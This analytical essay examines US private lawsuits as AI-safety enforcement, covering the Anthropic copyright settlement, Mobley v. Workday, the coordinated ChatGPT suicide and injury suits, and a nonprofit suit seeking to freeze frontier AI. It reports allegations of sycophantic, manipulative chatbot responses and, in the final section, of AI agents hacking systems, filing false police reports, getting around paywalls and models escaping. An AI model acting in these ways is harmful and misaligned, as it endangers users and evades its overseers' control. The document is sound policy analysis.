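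In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled against the authors on the new question about AI, finding that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, an exception to copyright. But he sided with them on an older question about piracy, ruling that the exception did not cover downloading pirated books to build a permanent library, as Milliot reported in *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025).

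In July he decided which copyright owners could proceed as a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) treats three sets of books differently:

| Books | Class certified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror | Yes | Catalogues identified the files |
| From Books3 | No | Many files had vague names, such as "math", and some were incomplete |
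| Bought in print and scanned | No | The fair-use ruling left little to claim |

Anthropic argued that it would be extremely difficult to work out which books it had copied and who owned each one. But it had downloaded the pirates' catalogues along with the books. These listed titles, authors, ISBNs and a hash for each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone could recompute the hash to check that a file matched its listing. Anthropic had itself used the catalogues to avoid downloading the same book twice.

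Anthropic's expert pointed to ten files, out of five million, that contained no book. Judge Alsup thought the parties could correct such errors before trial. He limited the class to books with a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration, and made certification conditional on the authors' lawyers filing a complete list of those books.

That list eventually contained 482,460 works. Copyright law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court can award as little as $200 per work if the infringer reasonably believed it was acting lawfully.

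| Damages per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 | $96 million |
| $750 | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic opposed combining the claims in a class action, arguing that statutory damages exist to make individual suits worthwhile, according to the Daily Journal. That is true for an author who expects $150,000, but not for one who expects $750 and must pay experts to search millions of files. Alsup also refused to count the size of the total damages against certification, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy*. Anthropic then asked an appeals court to review the certification, warning of nearly seven million potential claimants, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025).

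Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before the appeals court answered. It signed the outline of the deal in August 2025, the month after certification and a year after the authors sued.

### What the settlement did to Anthropic

A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the Anthropic settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works and that class members had validly opted out only 1,802 works by the deadline. As in Facebook's face-recognition settlement, the payment was large enough to be worth claiming and most class members were easy to notify.

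The judge also protected the class by awarding its lawyers less than they requested. They had first asked for $300 million in fees and later for $187.5 million. She valued their time at $27.1 million, multiplied that by 3.75 to reward the risk they took and the result they won, and awarded $101.6 million, or 6.8 percent of the fund.

Owners were due to receive about 70 percent of their money in the week of 23 November 2026 and the rest after Anthropic's last payment into the fund, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the first instalment of $2,203.56 per work had started to arrive. Law firms have filed two appeals over attorney fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). Cader noted in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement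 File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* (2026) that one notice of appeal is worded to cover the whole judgment, though the firms say they intend to focus on fees.

The case against Anthropic enforced copyright law. Nobody claimed that Claude was dangerous, and the court never considered how Anthropic tested it. The case still helps show whether a class action can put pressure on a frontier developer.

A group suit can win a large sum quickly. A public agency did not have to act first, and the authors did not have to explain to a jury how a language model works. Much of the proof came from Anthropic's own records and messages. Anthropic could afford the payment because it had just raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. A trial could have cost it far more than it had raised.

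The settlement was also large enough to deter piracy. The $1.5 billion comes to about $214 for each of the seven million files. If a printed copy costs $30, piracy has the higher expected cost for any developer that sees more than a 14 percent chance of having to pay such a settlement. Anthropic may not have needed the deterrent, because it hired a former Google executive to obtain books lawfully in February 2024, six months before the suit, but other developers now know how much piracy can cost.

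The settlement changed much less about Anthropic's conduct. The company must destroy the pirated files, except where the law requires it to preserve them as evidence. Some class members wanted it to delete AI models, credit its sources or pay for licences, but the judge said these demands went beyond the settlement. Anthropic said it had not used the two pirate libraries to train any model it had released commercially. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that Anthropic can still train on books it acquires lawfully.

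In return, the authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works as inputs. They can still sue over what its models produce and over anything it did on or after 25 August 2025. This narrow release protected them from the risk facing the injured users of the health chatbot, who could lose a large claim through a small settlement.

Graeber told NPR in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that he was proud a "ragtag bunch of authors" had won a meaningful sum, but he hesitated to call the result an all-out win. His caution is reasonable because the class gained money from a frontier developer but almost no control over what the developer builds.

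### Rejected before two in the morning

*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to AI safety, because it concerns what an AI system did to people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Mobley sued Workday in 2023, rather than the employers. This made his case harder, because US employment discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents but does not mention software vendors. Judge Rita Lin decided in July 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find jobs for people. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to its software. By that reasoning, a spreadsheet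 company is not an agent, because its product only carries out the employer's own choices.

This theory matters for enforcement because it lets applicants bring one suit against the company that designed the system. Otherwise, they would have to sue thousands of employers separately, and each could say that it did not know how the software worked. Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers control their hiring decisions.

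Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, leaving the claim of disparate impact. Under that theory, a practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. Yu and Hutson suggest that AI discrimination seldom reaches court partly because claimants must often prove intent. Having to prove intent is a serious obstacle in constitutional cases, but less so in employment law, where the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims since 1971.

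In May 2025 Lin let the age claims proceed as a collective action, a procedure that federal age discrimination law borrows from wage law. Unlike in a Rule 23 class action, people must opt in, and at first the plaintiffs need only show that they are similar enough for the court to notify others who could join. Once both sides have examined the evidence, the company can ask the judge to break up the group.

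The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom the platform did not recommend. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not consider the group's size a reason to withhold notice. In July 2025 she included applicants screened by HiredScore, an AI product Workday had bought.

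Workday objected that employers use its tools differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin found that the applicants shared a more basic question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. They also alleged the same injury, losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

Experts can test that allegation by comparing how often older and younger applicants pass the screening, without having to explain how the algorithm reaches its results. The comparison is harder if employers have adjusted the system in different ways or if application forms do not ask for age.

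Even so, the age claims face a legal risk unrelated to AI. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the disparate impact rule in the age discrimination statute protects employees but not applicants. Those rulings do not bind Lin, whose court is in California, but the Supreme Court could adopt the same reading.

Workday's potential liability is also much harder to estimate than Anthropic's. The statute provides lost wages, doubled if the violation was wilful, rather than a fixed sum per rejected applicant. Someone whom the software screened out might not have been hired anyway. If 100 million people were eligible and 2 percent joined, the court would have to consider two million work histories. An order to correct the screening would be simpler, and would help future applicants whether or not they had joined the suit.

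### When the agency changed its mind

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had already used the same law to sue iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had noticed the problem by applying twice with different birth dates. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 people, or up to about $1,800 each. That case was easy to prove because the age limits were written into the program, but Mobley's is harder because he alleges a bias that nobody explicitly programmed.

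The EEOC supported Mobley at first, telling the court in April 2024 that companies like Workday could be liable, and Lin accepted part of its argument. A year later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the EEOC decided to close pending complaints that rested on that theory alone. Lin authorised the collective action the month after Trump's order.

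The Workday case is strong evidence that private suits can survive a change of government. The law requires applicants to complain to the EEOC before suing, but it does not require the agency's agreement. An age discrimination claimant can go to court 60 days after filing the complaint. The applicants still benefited from public help, because the EEOC filed a brief when the judge was deciding whether their theory was legally possible. A later claimant with an equally new theory may not have that support.

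### Which safety breaches could a class sue over?

The two cases suited group treatment for different reasons. *Bartz* involved a list of works, each with a registered owner, and the law allowed one sum in damages for each work. *Mobley* concerned one vendor's screening system, which the applicants say treated them all the same way.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Mobley v. Workday* |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that covers everyone | Catalogues of the downloaded files | Pass rates in Workday's records |
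| Size of the group | Owners of 482,460 works | Possibly hundreds of millions |
| How people join | Automatically, unless they opt out | By opting in |
| What each can recover | An amount within a range set by statute | Lost wages, which differ from person to person |

Some breaches of AI safety obligations have these features much more than others. A false statement about safety made to every buyer, as in the health chatbot example, is the best candidate for a group suit because billing records list the buyers and each lost the same sum. The main obstacle to such a suit is a class waiver.

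A developer that secretly used private conversations for training would be in a similar position, because its logs would identify the users. The same would be true of a bank or landlord whose AI system screened every applicant, although someone would have to work out what each applicant lost.

Claims over a removed safeguard are only partly suited to a group suit. Suppose a company switches off its chatbot's warnings about drug doses for a month to make conversations longer. A judge could certify the question of whether that was careless as a single issue, because it is the same for every user. Whether the change injured someone has to be decided user by user, so injury claims usually proceed separately.

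A class action over a developer's failure to test a model for dangerous abilities would be difficult, even though everyone's claim would rest on the same omission. Unless something goes wrong, there is no list of victims, and no statute sets a sum for each person exposed to the risk. If an attacker used the model to cause a blackout, the victims might be easy to find through their electricity accounts, but they would still have to prove that the missing test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on it.

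## Injury suits over chatbots in California

People who say that a chatbot injured them or killed a relative have mostly sued individually. They most often name OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a single judge in San Francisco now has 33 of the suits against OpenAI. Many of the legal arguments in these suits come from an earlier case in Florida.

### From Garcia to the ChatGPT cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of such conversations. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including claims against Google, which had close ties to the company. Conway decided only whether Garcia would have a case if her allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence that the app caused the death.

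Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, they settled before the court ruled on the merits of the claims. The settlement cancelled a trial planned for November 2026.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him instructions for acting on them and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

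OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. It says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the complaints allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic (flattering users and agreeing with them). The suits come closest to enforcing a duty to test when they allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch before Google.

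The lawyers in the seven cases asked the California courts to combine them with *Raine*. On 3 February 2026 a judge agreed and added four newer cases, making twelve. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the group, officially called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. No jury has reached a verdict in any of them, and Swift reports that the litigation could last for years.

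The alleged harms have also become more varied. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their case closely resembles that of the users injured by the hypothetical health chatbot.

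### Separate suits in front of one judge

The lawyers in the ChatGPT cases pointed out in their petition, attached to San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), that all the cases involve the same defendants and the same version of the same product. They expected OpenAI to raise the same defences each time. One judge can therefore decide the shared legal questions once, and OpenAI's engineers do not have to answer the same questions in 33 cases.

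But like the thirty injured users of the health chatbot, the claimants differ too much for a class action. In the first eight cases, five people aged 16 to 48 died, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). For each person, a jury would have to read the conversations, examine the person's earlier health, and decide what difference the chatbot made. Each claim is also large enough to pay for a lawyer, and in a coordinated proceeding each family can refuse a settlement that the others accept.

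Coordination has drawbacks for claimants. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank's suit concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her and then himself. The order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, and barred motions about evidence in the meantime. That delayed the Raines, who had sued more than two months before the petitioners. Edelson PC represents both opponents and competes with the firms that filed the petition, so the dispute may also have been about which lawyers would lead the litigation.

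*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in the Northern District of California on 13 October 2026, is much better suited to a class action. A mother and her two children accuse OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and training its models on that data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. If OpenAI treated all the children's data the same way, a court can decide whether that was lawful without examining what each child typed. The judge has not yet certified a class.

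OpenAI's terms of service may be less of an obstacle in *Doe* than in a suit by adults, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. The company could still argue that the parents consented, or that a child who keeps using ChatGPT has accepted the terms. But even if the plaintiffs won completely, the suit would protect children's data rather than their safety, because OpenAI could stop training on their conversations without changing what ChatGPT tells a suicidal teenager.

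### Is a chatbot a product?

As in the EU, strict product liability applies however careful the manufacturer was, whereas someone injured by a service normally has to prove carelessness. The distinction between products and services is central to the San Francisco cases because OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service".

Character.AI made the same argument in *Garcia* and initially lost. Conway treated the app as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Mondaq describes the question as still open after the ruling. Both descriptions are defensible because the ruling only allowed the claims to continue, and the settlement prevented a final decision. The ruling doesn't bind California courts.

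California's social media cases are a closer guide. Thousands of young people, parents and schools have accused Meta and other companies of designing addictive platforms. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed the product liability claims but let negligence claims proceed. A month later, a federal judge handling similar suits decided to consider separately whether each feature resembled a product.

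Even under Kuhl's approach, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says the jury applied "product liability logic to algorithmic design". If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families can still argue that OpenAI was negligent. They would then depend more on the company's internal records, because they would have to show what it knew and failed to do.

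Calling ChatGPT a service could create new duties. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in March 2026 over legal help ChatGPT gave someone without a lawyer. According to Epstein Becker Green, the suit treats OpenAI as a provider with professional responsibilities. The parents in the epilepsy case also allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence.

### Design defects and warnings

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants who lack technical expertise, because the company has to justify its own engineering.

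National Law Review suggests that AI may not fit this analysis well. Programmers do not write a chatbot's sentences and often cannot explain why a model produced one word rather than another, so it is hard to identify the faulty part or propose a safer one. This is a serious problem for a claim about a single answer, but less so for claims about the features that the families criticise most, such as a memory that stores intimate details and the failure to end a conversation about suicide. Engineers can change those features without understanding every calculation inside the model.

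Sycophancy falls in between, because it comes from training. But OpenAI withdrew an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it. The withdrawal will help families argue that a safer design was possible, though it does not prove that the versions their relatives used were defective.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger it knew about and they did not. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, say they considered ChatGPT completely safe. They allege that it drew him into bleak philosophical conversations and later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. OpenAI can argue that its terms and its messages about crisis helplines gave enough warning. A jury would have to consider whether a parent would understand from a prompt to call a helpline that the chatbot itself may be dangerous.

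A duty to warn people other than the user is harder to establish. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That defence is weaker in the case of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months earlier. Families filed seven federal suits in San Francisco on 29 April (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that safety staff wanted to alert the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. Later suits blame officials responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image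 ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions but has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised.

A duty to report every flagged user would lead companies to report too many people who write violent fiction or express anger they never act on, because a company would risk a lawsuit only by staying silent. A duty limited to cases in which trained staff have identified a credible threat to particular people would avoid much of that problem and still cover what the Tumbler Ridge families allege.

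### What caused a suicide?

Causation is probably the hardest part of the families' cases. California courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and not held others responsible for it. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court made an exception where a defendant's negligence causes a mental illness that leaves the person unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide. The court set a lower standard for defendants who meant to cause serious distress. These rules may explain why the complaints emphasize dependency and delusion, and not only bad advice.

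OpenAI's evidence about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore matters, but it need not decide the case, because a chatbot can make an existing illness worse and the law does not require it to be the only cause. ChatGPT reportedly prompted him to seek help 100 times. This may show that the safeguards worked, or that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation anyway.

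The size of ChatGPT's audience makes it hard to infer anything from the number of suits. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of these people would have died by suicide if ChatGPT had never existed, and it may have helped others stay alive. Comparing outcomes under different versions of the model would be better evidence than a count of deaths, but only OpenAI has the data.

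Chat logs are more useful in individual cases, because they record what the person said before and after each answer. Four of the first eight cases use negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can establish carelessness. The petition cites California's criminal laws on manslaughter and assisting suicide. Under the same doctrine, breaking an AI statute that only an attorney general can enforce might still help an injured person prove negligence. A family would have to show that the violation caused the death and that the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

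A separate California law, in force since January 2026, bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation on other grounds.

### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages in private lawsuits. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

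Conway left open whether the output is protected, so Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represented Garcia, goes too far in reading the decision as a ruling that it is not. OpenAI has since raised the First Amendment in the Florida State case, where a victim's widow argues that it cannot protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A court could protect a chatbot's opinions on philosophy while allowing claims over features such as the lack of an age check. That distinction would be difficult to apply in the Habib case, because the conversations at issue were about philosophy.

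Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for content that other people provide. If a user posts a dangerous challenge on a social network, someone hurt attempting it usually cannot sue the network for publishing it. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so this protection is a poor fit for it. OpenAI still raised Section 230 as one of its defences against the Raines, and could argue that ChatGPT's answers draw on information from users and websites.

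The summary of Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* reports that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbots. *Garcia* does not support that claim, because Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. In May 2026, National Law Review treated Section 230 as an argument that AI companies may still make.

### Who acted first

The order of events allows a rough test of whether private claimants moved before public enforcers, and whether products changed afterwards.

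| Date | Private suits | Public enforcement and new laws | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | | Character.AI adds messages about suicide prevention |
| Apr 2025 | | | OpenAI withdraws a sycophantic version of GPT-4o |
| Aug 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| Sept 2025 | | The FTC questions seven chatbot companies | ChatGPT gets parental controls |
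| Oct 2025 | | California enacts SB 243 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| Nov 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | | Character.AI's restriction takes effect |
| Jan 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | SB 243 takes effect; Kentucky sues Character.AI | ChatGPT begins estimating users' ages |
| Feb 2026 | A judge coordinates twelve suits | Canadian ministers question OpenAI about Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT and promises to refer more threats to the police |
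| Apr 2026 | Seven Tumbler Ridge suits in San Francisco | Florida opens a criminal investigation of OpenAI | |
| June 2026 | | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| Oct 2026 | *Doe* and four more injury suits | Eight states sue OpenAI | |

Private claimants went to court first. Garcia sued Character.AI more than a year before any state did, and the Raines sued OpenAI about nine months before Florida did. The attorneys general sent their warning the day before the Raines sued, but the letter could not compel OpenAI to hand over documents or pay anyone.

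The states' later suits have a wider scope. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share much of their text. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the escape of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. A family suing over a suicide could hardly have included that claim, because the testing did not cause the death.

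The suits may also have changed the products, but this is less certain. Character.AI announced safety measures when Garcia sued, and OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and introduced them five weeks later. But newspapers had also reported both deaths prominently, senators held a hearing in September 2025, and California's legislature was already considering SB 243. When Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits probably contributed to both the reports and the questions, so these causes are not completely separate.

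OpenAI made other changes before the relevant suits. After users complained, it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o four months before the Raines sued. In February 2026, under pressure from the Canadian government, it promised to refer more threats to the police, before any of the Tumbler Ridge families sued. The litigation seems to have sped up protections for teenagers, but there is little public evidence that it changed how OpenAI tests its models. If the Habib family's allegations are true, the new protections did not reach a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT since 2023.

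One court order had an immediate effect, but it concerned only one user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The company had suspended his account the day before. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered it to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyers say OpenAI's safety system had previously flagged the man for "mass casualty weapons" and that an employee had restored his account.

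### What discovery can reveal

In discovery, each side of a US lawsuit must give the other relevant documents and make its witnesses available to answer questions under oath. This process gives private claimants something like a regulator's power to demand records.

The social media cases show how much discovery can add to public knowledge. Court filings made public in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the research without publishing the result, and says the method was flawed. The filings also quoted a former safety manager's testimony that Instagram accounts could incur 16 violations for sex trafficking before being suspended. Meta says it now removes such accounts immediately. Jurors with no technical training can understand such evidence.

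Discovery has so far revealed much less about chatbots. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's staff had debated what to do about the Tumbler Ridge gunwoman before any of the families sued. Relatives found many of the conversations on the victims' own devices. The accusations about rushed testing repeat what journalists had learned from employees. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will seek OpenAI's safety evaluations and its records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Those records would show whether the company knew about the dangers the families describe.

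Claimants also need people who can interpret such records. Edelson PC says it employs its own technologists to test and reverse-engineer AI systems, though it has a commercial reason to advertise its skills. Unlike a single family, the firm can afford experts because it shares in any recovery and can use the same knowledge in many cases.

Discovery can be painful for claimants too. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, and for any videos and eulogies. Such requests may help the company investigate other causes of a death, but can also discourage grieving families from suing. In the social media cases, the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*).

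Judges often keep sensitive documents secret until a trial, and a settlement can prevent the trial. Because Character.AI settled, the public never saw the evidence that Garcia's lawyers would have presented. The amount the families received is also secret, so other developers can't use it to estimate their liability for a similar death. Coordination reduces this problem in San Francisco because lawyers can share documents across the cases. If OpenAI settles with one family, the other 32 can still use what that family's lawyers found, although the public may have to wait to see it.

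### A right to sue that few people need

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots that only provide customer service. Operators must maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, which includes referring users to crisis services. Operators who know that a user is a minor must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

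An injured user can seek an injunction, damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and legal fees. If a court counted every missed reminder as a violation, a teenager who talked to a chatbot for six hours without a break every day for a year would have missed about 730 reminders, two a day, and could claim at least $730,000. The dispute over repeated fingerprint scans in Illinois was similar, except that the teenager would have to prove an injury.

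SB 243 has played little visible part in the litigation. The first twelve cases concern events from before it took effect. Mathias Habib died almost four months after it took effect, but when Tech Justice Law (2026) announced his family's suit and two others, the claims it listed were product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, manslaughter, wrongful death and encouraging suicide. The law's $1,000 minimum in damages adds little for a family that can claim millions of dollars for a death. Relying on the law would also start an argument about whether ChatGPT, which many people use for schoolwork, is a companion chatbot.

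SB 243 could be more useful to people with smaller injuries, such as a teenager who needed a few months of therapy. Damages for such an injury might not cover a lawyer's fees, but the law gives a right to recover those fees. An injunction could also make an operator add the missing safeguards for all users. However, the law requires procedures for dealing with users in crisis but does not require testing a model before its release, so nobody can use it to challenge the hurried testing described in the November 2025 complaints.

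## The suit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. They seek an injunction and no damages. They want a judge to act before a disaster happens, whereas the families in the California chatbot cases sued after somebody had died.

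Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which OpenAI did not discover until days later. The nonprofits also describe four incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the news reports they cite, OpenAI's models tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and entered an Australian government health database, and Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

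Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction". Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

The nonprofits seek two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best on the day of the complaint. The other would bar them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

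*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that no court had ruled by 13 November, and *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) mentioned no ruling four days later. Defendants in California generally have 30 days to answer after receiving a complaint, so the lack of comment or a ruling means little at this stage.

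The Florida Attorney General had already tried something similar. He sued OpenAI in June under the state's unfair practices law and public nuisance law. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion is still pending, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI replied that AI policies should apply to the whole industry, not just one company. The nonprofits have largely answered that objection by suing five companies.

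### A law that borrows other laws

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The "unlawful" part allows a claimant to sue over a breach of almost any other law, even one that gives private persons no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the state's Supreme Court let a private organisation sue a grocery chain for selling cigarettes to children, although the ban on such sales was a criminal law that prosecutors enforced.

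The law applies broadly, but private claimants can obtain only an injunction or the return of money that the company took from them, not damages. Since 2004, when voters narrowed the law, claimants must also have lost money or property themselves. A separate California statute lets a judge order the losing company to pay the legal fees of a claimant who has enforced an important public right, so a lawyer can afford to take a case that seeks only an injunction.

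The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, as Bot Mutiny lists them:

- letting AI systems build better AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to create artificial general intelligence, which would match humans at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
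- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control

No California statute bans developing superintelligence by name, so the nonprofits rely on the much broader law of public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as something that injures health, or obstructs the free use of property, for a whole community or a considerable number of people. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports allegations that closely follow this definition, namely that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems.

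Courts can apply nuisance law to a whole industry's product. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. They later agreed to pay $305 million. But cities and counties brought that case, and it concerned paint already in homes, whereas the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that a model nobody has built yet is a nuisance.

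A law against hacking would fit the fourth practice better, but California's main computer crime statute covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission, and OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing in July. A company that released a similar agent today would find it harder to claim ignorance.

### Whether the nonprofits have lost anything

The four organisations claim to have lost resources because they had to drop other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. None of them says that an AI agent hacked it.

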